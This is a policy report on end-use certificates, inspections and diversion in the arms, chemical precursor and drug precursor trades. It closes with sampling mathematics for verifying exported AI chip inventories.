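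### Punishing an ally, and what the paper is still good for

EU rules already require member states to assess "the record of the recipient country in respecting any re-export provision" before they license a sale. The suppliers that Conflict Armament Research consulted agreed that the United States had diverted their goods where a certificate banned retransfer. If member states had applied the rule strictly, they would have counted this against the next American order.

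But exporters seldom punish an ally, probably in part because they would lose sales. Between March 2014 and March 2016, Romania delivered about 43,000 rockets to the US Army in consignments that Conflict Armament Research later matched to weapons recovered from Islamic State. Most of those rockets may never have gone near the group, but Romanian factories would have lost the whole order if the government had refused to export them. GRIP, a Belgian peace research institute, notes in *Containing diversion* (2016) that denying a licence is bad for business. Romania also relies on the United States for its defence. And an exporting government may privately approve of what its ally did with the weapons, or may not want to publicise that it misjudged a buyer.

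The main penalty, refusing the next licence, therefore hurts the exporter as well as the buyer. Exporters can most easily impose it on a small buyer with few allies, although a powerful ally of the exporter can pass on far more weapons.

The record gives little support to the idea that certificates deter diversion, but they are more useful as evidence of a breach. In 2002 and 2003 Romania sold rifles and rockets to an American company on import certificates that did not ban retransfer. Some of these weapons also reached Islamic State, but Conflict Armament Research concluded that the United States had been free to re-export them. The later Romanian rockets reached the same group, but the suppliers had a signed promise against retransfer. They could therefore call the transfer a diversion, and a licensing officer could weigh that breach in later decisions.

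A signed certificate also gives investigators a place to start. The Burkina Faso certificate gave the UN panel the name of an officer, a date and a company in Gibraltar. In Germany, false certificates led to convictions and cost Heckler & Koch money, even though the courts treated the certificates as separate from the licence.

Liability depends heavily on who can be brought to court. A court in Panama City threw out the charges against the man accused of supplying the forged Panamanian certificate, according to LatinNews' *Central America dealing with US demands for downsizing*. German prosecutors succeeded against people who had worked for a German company, but Bulgaria has no comparable way to prosecute the US Army.

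## Chemical precursors: certificates in a trade full of middlemen

Chemicals are much harder to trace than rockets in numbered crates. Once a factory has used a drum of solvent to make paint, nobody can trace the solvent by a number, and the paperwork may be the only record of where it went. That paperwork also passes through many middlemen. A manufacturer often sells to a distributor, who sells to a trader, who hires a freight forwarder and a customs agent. The manufacturer may never deal with the end user.

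### Three lists of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans chemical weapons and sorts the chemicals it monitors into three lists, called schedules. The rules are stricter for chemicals that pose a greater risk, according to *Controlled Chemicals* by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty's inspections.

Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and chemicals close to them, with little or no other use. Schedule 2 chemicals have more civilian uses, and industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The 2023 trade figures that OPCW (2025) compiled from its members' declarations show the difference in scale.

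| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared trade in 2023 | 29 transfers | About 9,336 tonnes | About 569,311 tonnes |
| Trade with states outside the treaty | Banned | Banned since 29 April 2000 | Allowed with an end-use certificate |
| What members declare besides imports and exports | Production, acquisition, consumption, storage | Production, processing, consumption | Production |

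At the end of 2024, only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Seven members reported exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to three non-members in 2023. The certificate therefore covers a small part of the trade, but it applies to countries where the OPCW has no routine right to inspect factories.

### The five statements

A member that exports a Schedule 3 chemical to a non-member must require a certificate from the receiving state. Under the treaty text reproduced by Acts Online, the certificate has to state:

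- that the chemicals will be used only for purposes the convention allows;
- that nobody will retransfer them;
- their types and quantities;
- their end uses;
- the names and addresses of the end users.

The American version, in the eCFR, has the same five parts but also rules out transfer to other end uses. If a factory bought a chemical for pesticides and then switched to making plastics, it would break its government's promise under the American wording but not under the treaty's, since the treaty allows both uses. The American wording makes the stated use easier to check, because an inspector who finds the chemical in a different process doesn't have to work out whether the new purpose is peaceful.

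The importing country's foreign ministry issues the certificate, unless its government has designated another agency. The American regulation lists the known issuing agencies, so an official can at least check whether the right office signed. But the consignee who passes the certificate to the exporter may be a trader, and BIS may see the certificate only after the goods have left.

One certificate can cover many shipments, so it resembles VEU status more than an arms certificate tied to a single sale. But unlike the VEU list for China, it states a total quantity, which limits how much of the chemical can be misused under one signature.

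A government's signature gives some protection against a dishonest company, because the ministry can ask whether the factory exists and what it makes, but much less against a dishonest government. Syria ran a chemical weapons programme while it was outside the convention, which it joined in 2013. Until then, any certificate for a Schedule 3 shipment to Syria would have been signed by officials of the government running that programme.

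### Why certificates were not enough for Schedule 2

Members at first used the same kind of certificate for exports of Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members as they did for Schedule 3. After 28 April 2000, all Schedule 2 trade with non-members was banned, including imports, according to a proposed American rule reposted in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*.

The treaty's drafters had several reasons to treat the two schedules differently. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a greater risk, so a false promise about them could do more harm. Banning their trade with non-members would also disrupt less trade than a similar ban on Schedule 3 chemicals, which members now trade in about sixty times the quantity by weight. The ban gave countries a reason to join that a certificate would not have, because a non-member's factories would lose their suppliers and customers in every member state, though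 how many countries joined for this reason is unclear. The three-year delay gave governments time to ratify and companies time to find other sources.

The drafters left open whether Schedule 3 should follow. The treaty required members to consider further measures in 2002, five years after it entered into force, and they have kept the certificate.

### Sales that need no certificate

Most Schedule 3 trade takes place between members, and the treaty requires no end-use certificate for it. This rule rests on the assumption that each member controls its own companies. But according to OPCW (2021), only 62 percent of members had laws in July 2020 that fully covered the first set of measures the treaty requires.

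Members also don't declare which companies use Schedule 3 chemicals, including imported ones. They report how much their factories produced and how much crossed their borders. In 2024, OPCW inspectors visited 10 of the 374 Schedule 3 plant sites open to inspection. Those 374 sites make the chemicals, so a paint factory that only buys them would not be included.

The certificate is weakest when chemicals are resold. The promise against retransfer works reasonably well if the buyer is a factory that will use up the whole delivery. But a distributor often buys before it knows its customers, so it can't truthfully name every end user. Governments later had the same problem with resellers of AI chips. A sale to a chemical distributor in a member state needs no certificate. If the distributor then sells to a non-member, that sale does need one, but enforcement depends on officials in the distributor's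 country noticing the sale.

Many useful chemicals aren't in the schedules. Governments can add them to their own control lists or to sanctions against a particular country, and two of the cases below depended on such rules.

### Seven in ten large transfers do not match

Trade between members leaves two records, because the exporting and importing countries each report it to OPCW. OPCW adds up the exports one country declares to another and compares the total with the imports the other country declares. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) describes two kinds of discrepancy. In one, a country declares a trade above the reporting threshold and the other declares nothing. In the other, both declare the trade but their figures differ by more than the threshold. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the threshold is 30 tonnes a year.

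According to OPCW, members declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals for 2023. For 567 of the 807 transfers above the threshold, or 70 percent, the exporting and importing countries' declarations did not match. These mismatches involved 89 countries. The Stimson Center gives almost the same result for 2019, when 581 of 817 did not match. OPCW writes to the countries concerned every year, but the rate hardly changed over those four years.

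Honest governments can report different figures for the same transfer, so these discrepancies do not mean that 70 percent of the chemicals went missing. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) describes the causes, most of which are mundane. Clerks make typing errors or report litres as kilograms. Some countries use a comma as the decimal mark, so "1,500 tonnes" there means one and a half tonnes. If an exporter declares a shipment as the wrong listed chemical and the importer declares it correctly, a single delivery can produce two mismatches. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January can also produce two, because the two countries report it in different years.

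Differences in national rules also cause trading partners' declared totals to differ. The Belgian region of Wallonia, according to Economie Wallonie's *Schedule 3 products*, asks companies to declare Schedule 3 trade once it reaches 500 kilograms per product and country. If its trading partner collects reports only on much larger sales, the partner's total will leave out many of the same deliveries. Some governments also apply the treaty's threshold to each company separately, when they should apply it to the country's total.

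Middlemen cause two of the problems on OPCW's list. An exporter may report a country that the goods only passed through, so the real destination declares an import with no matching export. Or the goods may enter a free port without the knowledge of its government. These mismatches are the most worth investigating because at least one government has lost track of where the chemicals went. But OPCW does not publish how many mismatches each cause explains. Its reply form also has an option for a government that has checked its records and found no error, which leaves the mismatch unresolved.

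With several hundred mismatches a year, a real diversion would look much like a clerical error. The comparison also comes late, because countries report a year's trade in the following year, and only 76 of the 102 that submitted declarations for 2023 did so on time. At best, officials learn of a problem months after a factory could have used the chemical.

Records of Schedule 1 transfers are more consistent. Members have to notify OPCW of these transfers in advance, and for 2023 both countries involved notified and declared 28 of the 29. The quantities are tiny and the goods are closely guarded, so one would expect better records anyway. But it also helps that officials on both sides have to report each shipment before it leaves, instead of reconstructing an annual total from company returns.

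### Four cases and the safeguards that failed

Alcolac International, a chemical company in Maryland, pleaded guilty in 1989 to knowingly breaking American export law. It had sold a German trader a chemical used in inks and textiles, which the convention later put in Schedule 2. The export papers gave false destinations for goods that were going to Iran. The customs check failed first, because officers accepted the stated destination, although customs investigators later built the case against the company. A certificate would probably have made little difference, because certificates depend on a seller who wants to know the truth about the buyer, and Alcolac admitted that it knew.

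Some of Alcolac's product also reached Iraq through a Dutch trader, Frans van Anraat, who supplied Saddam Hussein's government with more than a thousand tonnes of the same chemical in the 1980s. Iraq used it to make the poison gas that killed Kurdish civilians and Iranians. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes but acquitted him of complicity in genocide, because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of any genocidal intent. After two appeals, his sentence was sixteen and a half years.

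Suppliers dealt with Van Anraat, a trader, and his companies, and the goods went through other countries before they reached Iraq. Licensing failed because a requirement that depends on the declared destination has no effect if the first declared destination is harmless, and nobody made Van Anraat show who would finally use the chemical. He was eventually convicted, but only 17 years after his last deliveries.

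In the British case, the government knew the chemicals were going to Syria. In January 2012, during Syria's civil war, it licensed a company to export sodium fluoride and potassium fluoride there. The stated use was finishing aluminium for window frames and showers. Neither chemical is in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, but both need a British export licence because they could be used in weapons. The government revoked the licences in July 2012, after the EU tightened its sanctions, and told Parliament's arms export committees that nothing had been shipped under them.

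Ministers argued that they had no grounds to refuse the licence in January 2012. The committees' chairman, Sir John Stanley, thought the decision highly questionable, and he had the better argument. The described use was plausible, but the British government had little hope of checking it by then, and the Syrian state could have taken the chemicals from an honest importer. The licensing decision failed, and revoking the licence stopped the export only because the company had not yet shipped the chemicals. Five earlier licences, issued between 2004 and 2010, had allowed exporters to send sodium fluoride to Syria for products such as toothpaste.

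Three Belgian companies sent about 168 tonnes of isopropanol, a common solvent, to Syria and Lebanon between 2014 and 2016 without applying for a licence. Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention by then, and isopropanol isn't a scheduled chemical, so the treaty required no certificate. But since 2013 EU sanctions had required a licence to sell the purer grades to Syria. An Antwerp court convicted the companies and two managers in February 2019. The companies said that they hadn't known about the licence rule and that customs had cleared their shipments for years.

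That was no defence for the companies, one of which was a customs agent, but it does describe a failure of the customs check. The declarations named both the product and the country, and comparing them with the sanctions list would have been enough to stop the goods. The Belgian authorities didn't need to uncover a lie to do this, whereas the officers who saw Alcolac's papers did.

Such cases continue. In July 2025, VERTIC (2025), a London research group on treaty verification, reported in its newsletter on arrests in Spain over alleged illegal transfers of dual-use chemicals.

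### Asking the other government first

Drug control has a more direct way to check a buyer's papers. Producers of methamphetamine, heroin and fentanyl need chemicals that also go into medicines, perfumes and plastics, and the 1988 UN drug convention now covers 51 of these precursors. Article 12 of the convention lets an importing country ask for notice of shipments before they leave. The exporting country must then tell it the seller, the buyer, the chemical, the quantity, and the expected place and date of arrival.

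An official in the importing country can check whether the buyer exists, holds a permit and placed the order, and whether the quantity makes sense for its business. If something is wrong, the official objects and the exporting authority can hold the shipment. Since 2006 governments have exchanged these notices through PEN Online (Pre-Export Notification Online), a system run by the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), the independent body that monitors the drug treaties. Only national authorities have access, so the notices do not pass through brokers.

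The main advantage of notification over an end-user certificate that arrives with the order is that the notice goes to someone who has other records to compare it with. A buyer's statement can be complete, properly stamped and false, and reading it more carefully may not reveal the lie. Checking with the importing country would probably have exposed the forged Panamanian police order. Notification would also have exposed a false destination like those on Alcolac's papers, provided officials in the named country had asked who was supposed to receive the goods.

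In March 2025, authorities used PEN Online to stop three tons of a fentanyl precursor. The chemical had come under the convention only in December 2024, according to the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026). Before then, the treaty would not have required notice of the shipment. INCB estimates that the three tons could have made between 1.4 and 3.3 tons of fentanyl. The figure in the headline of Mishra's *UN drug alert stops shipment that could have made 1.6 billion lethal* (2026) is the top of a range of 700 million to 1.6 billion possible doses.

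Mishra reports that more than 190 countries and territories took part in the system in 2025, and that it handled over 34,000 planned shipments. But taking part can mean little more than having an account. In its precursors report for 2024, INCB counted 145 countries that used the system regularly and said it had no information about a responsible authority in 13 countries.

The importing government also has to read the notice. According to slides INCB presented in 2025, 85 percent of the about 500,000 notices sent since 2006 had been viewed. That leaves roughly 75,000 unopened, and for those shipments the exporting government was relying on the buyer's papers. Article 12 requires the exporting country to send the information but doesn't require the importing country to answer, so the exporting government has to decide how to interpret the lack of a reply.

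INCB reports that diversion of legally made narcotic drugs is very low and that diversion of psychotropic medicines has virtually stopped. Those claims are about finished drugs, for which governments also issue import and export permits. The evidence on precursors is less encouraging. INCB describes a suspected diversion of 500 kilograms each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, both ingredients of cold medicines, on their way from Europe to Africa. The exporting side had notified the shipments through PEN Online.

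Traffickers have also moved to chemicals outside the treaty. Governments reported more than 500 new incidents involving precursors or equipment to INCB in the year to November 2024. The incidents involved 147 substances, only 18 of them under international control. For uncontrolled chemicals, INCB runs a voluntary version of the system, PEN Online Light, which 42 governments were using. The chemical weapons certificate has the same gap, which left out isopropanol, but the gap for drug precursors changes faster because producers design new substitutes that are not yet listed.

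### When the authorised importer is the suspect

Zhenli Ye Gon owned Unimed Pharm Chem México, a company that the Mexican government had authorised to import pseudoephedrine. In March 2007 police searched his house in Mexico City and found more than $200 million in cash. Mexican prosecutors accused him of importing chemicals for methamphetamine producers, including shipments that arrived after the company's authorisation had ended. He has denied the charges. American prosecutors also charged him, but a judge dismissed that case in 2009 at their request. The United States extradited him to Mexico in 2016 after years of litigation.

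If the accusations are true, the case involves two different failures. Customs should have noticed that the company no longer had permission for the later shipments. The earlier, authorised imports are the harder problem. An exporting government that asked Mexico about Unimed in those years would have been told, correctly, that the company was real, held a permit and had placed the order. Notification compares the buyer's papers with the importing government's records, and Unimed was a legitimate importer in those records.

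Authorities might catch such a company by comparing a country's orders with its needs. If a country's medicine makers need 50 tons of pseudoephedrine a year and its importers order 150, somebody should ask about the other 100, even if every importer has a permit. INCB therefore collects governments' estimates of their countries' legitimate needs for each chemical. Only 84 of the annual forms it received for 2023 contained estimates for ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, and some of the estimates it holds are more than ten years old.

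The estimates can also depend on the importers. INCB urges governments calculating a national estimate to be vigilant about the quantities companies say they need. If a health ministry adds up its importers' requests without checking them, an exporting government that consults the estimate will be comparing the buyer's order with the buyer's own forecast.

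## Checks after delivery and the limits on them

An inspector who visits the buyer can collect evidence other than the buyer's own statements. But a few inspectors have to cover a great many deliveries, and the host government decides what they may see.

### From shipping records to a visit

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (May 2026) describes how BIS carries out end-use checks on goods at risk of reaching Russia or Belarus. Specialists in the United States search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments, and supervisors approve their choices. A specialist then tells the foreign government, the buyer or both that a check is coming.

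An export control officer, a BIS official posted to an American embassy or consulate, usually makes the visit and recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is using the goods as the licence and the rules require. "Unfavourable" means the officer saw signs of a breach, such as diversion. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or had no office at the address. After an unfavourable or unverified rating, the specialist should add the buyer to an internal watch list, so that licensing staff look more closely at its next application. An unfavourable rating should also lead to a preliminary investigation, if nobody has opened one already.

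BIS had 11 of these officers in 2022 and 2023, and two agents based in the United States travelled to countries the officers did not cover. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025, in the copy on Congress.wiki, still gives the number as 11. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, the agency completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, and the officers did about 88 percent of them. If there were still 11 officers, each did nearly 150 checks, or about three a week. The agency grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but GAO found that it had no long-term workforce plan. Congress has since provided money for more officers.

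The auditors were more worried about how BIS chose what to check. Specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand, and most of those interviewed did not know about or did not use the document that set the agency's priorities. One specialist looked at shipments 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Checking an old shipment can still reveal a diversion, but officials are then less likely to recover the goods.

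Blue Lantern, the State Department's programme for checking arms that companies sell abroad, also selects which cases to check. Officials compare the names on licence applications with a watch list of about 295,000 entities, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, and in fiscal year 2025 they reviewed more than 173,000 matches. That year they began checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries, up from 292 in 70 countries the year before. Embassy staff usually carry out the checks.

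Golden Sentry covers arms that the US government itself sells or gives to other governments. The recipient promises to use the arms only for their intended purpose, keep them secure, ask before transferring them, and let American officials observe. These terms appear in *Golden Sentry End-Use Monitoring Program*, a page by DSCA, the Pentagon agency that runs the program. Military staff at each embassy do at least one routine check every quarter, often while visiting a base for another reason. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) describes a case in which one of them noticed markings on American-supplied vehicles that suggested the wrong unit had them.

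Golden Sentry has stricter rules, which the Pentagon calls enhanced end-use monitoring, for sensitive items such as portable missiles and night-vision devices. Each year, staff must inspect the storage sites and count every item by serial number. This is a big advantage over BIS checks and Blue Lantern, because staff should discover a missing missile even if nobody suspected the buyer. It also takes far more work, which is hardest to do during a war.

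### What an unfavourable result means

The State Department closed about 350 Blue Lantern cases in fiscal year 2025, and 27 percent of them were unfavourable. The share was more than a third in 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*, and 30 percent in 2022, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report*. The figures do not mean that more than a quarter of these arms are diverted.

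Suppose buyers divert 100 of 10,000 shipments. Officials check the 200 that look most suspicious and find 50 of the diversions. A quarter of their checks have a bad result, although buyers diverted only 1 percent of all shipments. If officials got better at choosing which shipments to check, the share of bad results would rise even if buyers behaved the same.

An unfavourable result often does not show that arms were diverted, either. The most common cause in 2025 was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. In 29 cases the State Department had damaging information about a foreign party or thought it unreliable, and in 20 it could not confirm the order or the delivery. In nine it could not confirm that the foreign party existed, and five involved poor storage. Some of these buyers may have diverted arms, but none of these findings proves it. Blue Lantern also includes checks before shipment,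 when the buyer has nothing to divert.

Regional rates are even less reliable. The unfavourable share for South and Central Asia rose from 16.7 percent to 50 percent in a year, but the region had only about 16 of the new checks, so a few cases could explain the change.

BIS used a similar figure to defend itself to the auditors, saying its checks worked because almost 20 percent of those related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 had not been favourable. Of the 676 checks, 132 were not favourable, but 94 of those were unverified and only 38, or under 6 percent of all checks, were unfavourable. An unverified result is still useful, because a company that nobody can find should not be receiving controlled goods, though it doesn't show where the goods went.

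### Overdue missiles in Ukraine

In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the United States had not properly tracked more than $1 billion of sensitive weapons sent to Ukraine (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon watchdog raps 'delinquent' tracking of over $1B in high-tech weapons*, 2024). On 2 June 2023, about 60 percent of the items under enhanced monitoring were overdue for a count. An item became overdue if nobody had counted it within 90 days of its entry in the Pentagon's database, or within a year of the previous count.

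The American embassy in Kyiv had closed at the start of the invasion, and its staff resumed limited counts inside Ukraine only by October 2022. Ukrainian units had not recorded which Javelin and Stinger missiles they fired, and the Pentagon had been slow to enter serial numbers in its own database. The database could not show whether an overdue missile was in a depot or had been fired or stolen, so the finding was about record-keeping and gave no estimate of theft.

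DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) reports that the overdue share had fallen to 12 percent, worth about $200 million, by 31 May 2024. The share fell even though the total value of the sensitive items had grown from $1.69 billion to $2.61 billion.

Much of this improvement came from Ukraine's own reports. Since December 2022 the Pentagon has let governments in war zones count their own weapons, and Ukraine began sending quarterly lists. American staff then removed fired, lost and destroyed items from the overdue list. This made the records much better but added little independent checking. The lists also wrongly recorded 421 items as lost, destroyed or used, which Ukraine later found in its stocks. Those errors are harmless, but they show that American officials often could not confirm for themselves what had happened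 to a weapon.

Weapons from third countries were a separate problem. Other governments had passed American-made weapons to Ukraine with the State Department's consent, and 30 percent of these items had no inventory data. The retransfer clause had worked as intended, since the owners had asked permission. But no rule required anyone to tell the American officials in Kyiv that a transfer was coming, and the people who were supposed to count the weapons were not told about the permission.

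The latest account, the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve's *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026), covers the period to the end of June 2026 and reports that the Pentagon had found no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse of the weapons it had supplied. The Pentagon does not count capture on the battlefield as illicit diversion, and the State Department's law-enforcement bureau, which supplies its own equipment, still could not send staff close to the front. Even so, the finding is somewhat reassuring after more than four years of war, because large leaks from Ukraine would probably have left traces, as Islamic State's rockets did when they turned up in Iraq within months of leaving the factory.

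As in Ukraine, the Pentagon's tracking fell short in Israel. Before the war in Gaza, it had records for 69 percent of the sensitive items it had supplied there, but by November 2024 for only 44 percent, according to Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025). Investigators blamed a staff shortage and changed conditions in Israel.

### Counting weapons without seeing their use

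Even a perfect count would show only that the buyer still had the weapons, not how the buyer had used them. In 2018 Guatemala's government sent armed vehicles past the American embassy in what looked like an attempt at intimidation. The United States had supplied the vehicles for border security and work against drug trafficking. An inspector could still have found every vehicle the next morning, in good repair and with the right serial number.

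In a 2022 report on Guatemala, El Salvador and Honduras, GAO concluded that Golden Sentry's checks were not designed to detect whether a government used equipment for an unauthorised purpose, although the buyer's promise covers purpose as well as transfer and security. GAO asked the Pentagon to assess whether the programme gave reasonable assurance about use. Two years later, officials were still working with the State Department on a study.

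The problem is worse for bombs, because an inspector can't count a bomb that has been used, and counting the ones left in a depot doesn't show what the others hit. In another 2022 report, GAO looked at American military support for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates during their war in Yemen. Officials could not show that they had investigated any possible unauthorised use of the equipment, despite many reports of air strikes that killed civilians.

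The Pentagon has told senators that monitoring the operational use of transferred weapons is "not feasible". The senators' letter, in Vote Smart's *Warren, Sanders, Lee Call on Departments of Defense and State*, quotes the Pentagon's reasons: the volume of weapons, too few staff, lack of access to the fighting, and danger to its personnel. These are good reasons not to send inspectors to a front line, but weaker reasons not to follow up reports from other people. GAO found in 2025 that the Pentagon's list of possible violations included 12 that officials had learned about from news or social media.

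### Swiss grenades and Jordanian depots

In 2012 journalists found that fighters in Syria had Swiss-made hand grenades. Switzerland had sold them to the United Arab Emirates in 2003 and 2004. The Emirates had then given some to Jordan, and from there they reached Syria. Switzerland had relied on the buyer's promise and had no system for checking it.

Since 1 November 2012 Switzerland has been able to reserve a right of inspection when it licenses an arms export, according to SECO, the Swiss economic affairs secretariat. In 2024 it sent inspectors to Bangladesh, Croatia, Cyprus, India, Malta and Serbia. In 2015 Germany announced similar inspections for small arms sold to governments outside the EU, NATO and a few close partner countries. It made its first visit, to India, in 2017. The buyer has to agree to the inspections in its end-use certificate. An inspection could have helped in the Heckler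 & Koch case if inspectors had gone to the Mexican states named on the certificates and looked for the rifles there.

However, a buyer can still block an inspection that the exporter has a right to make. Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors* reports that Swiss inspectors who went to Jordan in February 2025 could verify only slightly more than a third of the weapons. The Jordanians did not let them see certain weapons, and there was "no trace" of some others. Jordan may have kept the withheld weapons in a secret base for ordinary military reasons, but Switzerland cannot tell. The most it can do is take the refusal into account when Jordan next applies. The Swiss parliament has voted to relax the law so that buyers need not always promise to keep the weapons, and the broadcaster SRF expects fewer inspections as a result.

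Host governments affect visits even when they allow them. American officials have no power to enter a foreign factory, so they normally arrange a date, and advance notice gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. China's commerce ministry arranges BIS's visits and sends officials along, under the same 2004 understanding that complicated reviews of validated end-users. Those officials can help an inspector get in, but employees are unlikely to speak freely about military customers in front of their own government.

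### A deadline for China

On 7 October 2022, the day it announced broad controls on advanced chips for China, BIS also changed its response to governments that kept postponing checks. If the host government prevented a check on a company for 60 days after BIS asked for it, BIS would begin moving that company to the Unverified List, a public list of foreign parties whose reliability BIS has been unable to confirm. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions to supply listed parties, and must get a signed statement about end use before sending them controlled goods that need no licence.

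If another 60 days passed without a check, BIS would begin moving the company to the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company most or all controlled goods, and BIS often refuses to grant one.

The policy punishes a company for its government's behaviour, which is unfair to an honest company. But it also gives the company a strong reason to lobby its government to allow a visit, which matters because BIS can't pressure a foreign ministry directly. BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List on the day it announced the policy. BIS removed about 25 organisations in December 2022, after China had allowed checks, and another 27 in August 2023.

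The number of checks also rose. Commerce Department OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts 62 post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong combined in fiscal year 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. These figures include some checks that BIS approved but never carried out, though the removals from the list followed actual visits. The policy, which took effect in the first days of fiscal year 2023, probably deserves a good part of the credit. China's lifting of pandemic restrictions that winter would have made visits easier anyway, but the 2024 count was about twice the 84 checks recorded in each of 2020 and 2021.

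In December 2022 BIS moved nine Russian parties from the Unverified List to the Entity List because their government was still preventing checks. The threat of losing legal access to sensitive American goods did not work on Russia because its companies had already lost access to most of them.

### Deterrence, leads and unfinished paperwork

Supporters of these programmes argue that, besides finding missing goods, checks give buyers who might be visited a reason to follow the rules, and that a bad result can give investigators a lead.

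Some evidence supports the second claim. The May 2026 audit found that BIS had an investigative lead on file for 31 of the 38 unfavourable checks related to Russia and Belarus. The checks may not have produced all 31 leads, because investigators may already have suspected some of the buyers. It is too early to know how many leads will end in penalties. BIS had opened 290 cases involving the two countries and closed only seven, and such cases generally take four or five years.

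Deterrence is much harder to show. A buyer who stays honest for fear of a visit looks the same as one who would have been honest anyway, and the auditors concluded that BIS had no real ability to measure how much its checks improved compliance. They also thought that checking less than 1 percent of exports gave no assurance of reducing the threat. BIS replied that most American exports, such as farm products, are outside its authority or pose little risk, which is a fair objection to the percentage. But BIS also rejected a recommendation to work out how many risky shipments it should check, saying an "arbitrary number" would encourage hasty inspections. The auditors answered that the agency already sets annual targets.

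Any deterrent effect also depends on what BIS does after a bad result, and its record is poor. BIS added the parties in only eight of the 94 unverified cases to the Unverified List. Specialists admitted that they should have nominated the parties in another 19. In one of those cases, the company had ignored BIS's request and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody submitted the nomination. BIS supervisors blamed staff turnover.

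The June audit found similar lapses for China. Of 642 post-shipment checks approved over five years, 99 were still open in BIS's system months or years later. BIS had never carried out 23 of them, which covered goods worth about $1.75 million, and its managers learned this from the auditors. In 13 of the other 76, the check had bad results but specialists had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list. BIS objected to the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement, but agreed to supervise the checks more closely.

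The State Department has the same weakness with government arms sales. By February 2025 the Pentagon's list contained 158 possible violations, most reported since 2019. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress in that time and could not show that it had assessed whether most of the others met the legal test for reporting. GAO asked about 12 incidents in detail. While they were under investigation, American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 governments involved. The official responsible for one incident, in which a military vehicle had allegedly gone to a terrorist organisation, could not remember it.

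After confirming one unauthorised transfer, the State Department paused security assistance to the country involved and redirected millions of dollars. Hiring more inspectors would not by itself make such responses more common, because in many of these cases someone had already reported the problem to Washington.

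## How much inspection a certificate needs

Inspectors who can't count everything can count a random sample. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a 2023 paper, gives the reason for choosing at random: *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that a state then can't cheat with items it knows nobody will inspect. The mathematics is that of drawing balls from an urn without putting them back, as *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) points out. Suppose a buyer should have N items, d of them are missing, and an inspector checks n at random. The chance of finding at least one missing is

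1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. The fraction is the chance that every item on the inspector's list happens to be present. For a small sample, the result is close to

1 − (1 − d/N)^n

because each check has a chance of 1 − d/N of landing on an item that is still there.

If a hypothetical operator has 10,000 chips and 100 are missing, checking 50 gives an inspector just under a 40 percent chance of discovering the loss, and checking 300 gives a 95 percent chance. About 300 checks are enough for a 95 percent chance whenever 1 percent of the chips are missing, even if the total is 10 million. But if only 100 are missing from a million, the inspector needs nearly 30,000 checks for the same chance.

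The 95 percent is the chance of discovering a loss of 100 chips, not the chance that all the chips are there after a clean inspection. An operator who had lost five chips would pass the same 300 checks about 86 percent of the time. The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every substitute they check. If they missed half of those, the chance of discovering the 100-chip loss would fall from 95 to 78 percent.

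The formula needs a list of the chips that should be at each site. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power to China by the end of 2025, though the estimate rests partly on a guess about how much smuggling comes to light. If there were a complete world register and 3 percent of the chips on it were missing from their sites, 100 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. No such register exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) says that BIS's records show what exporters have shipped over time, but not what is at a site now. Data center VEUs are an exception, because they have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Certification can therefore supply the list, but the buyer writes it, so officials still have to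 compare it with exporters' records.

### When one site has all the losses

Suppose the 10,000 chips are in 50 data centers with 200 each, and all 100 missing chips belong to one of them.

| How inspectors choose | Chips checked | Chance of discovering the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 300 chips at random from the full list | 300 | 95% |
| 5 sites at random, 60 chips at each | 300 | 10% |
| 5 sites at random, every chip at each | 1,000 | 10% |
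| 48 sites at random, 60 chips at each | 2,880 | 96% |

Visiting five of the 50 sites gives a one in ten chance of including the bad one, and counting more chips at honest sites doesn't improve that chance. An official who visited five sites and entered 300 chips into the formula would claim 95 percent confidence when the true figure was 10 percent. Choosing chips from the full list avoids this mistake, but it saves no travel because the 300 chips would be spread over nearly all 50 sites.

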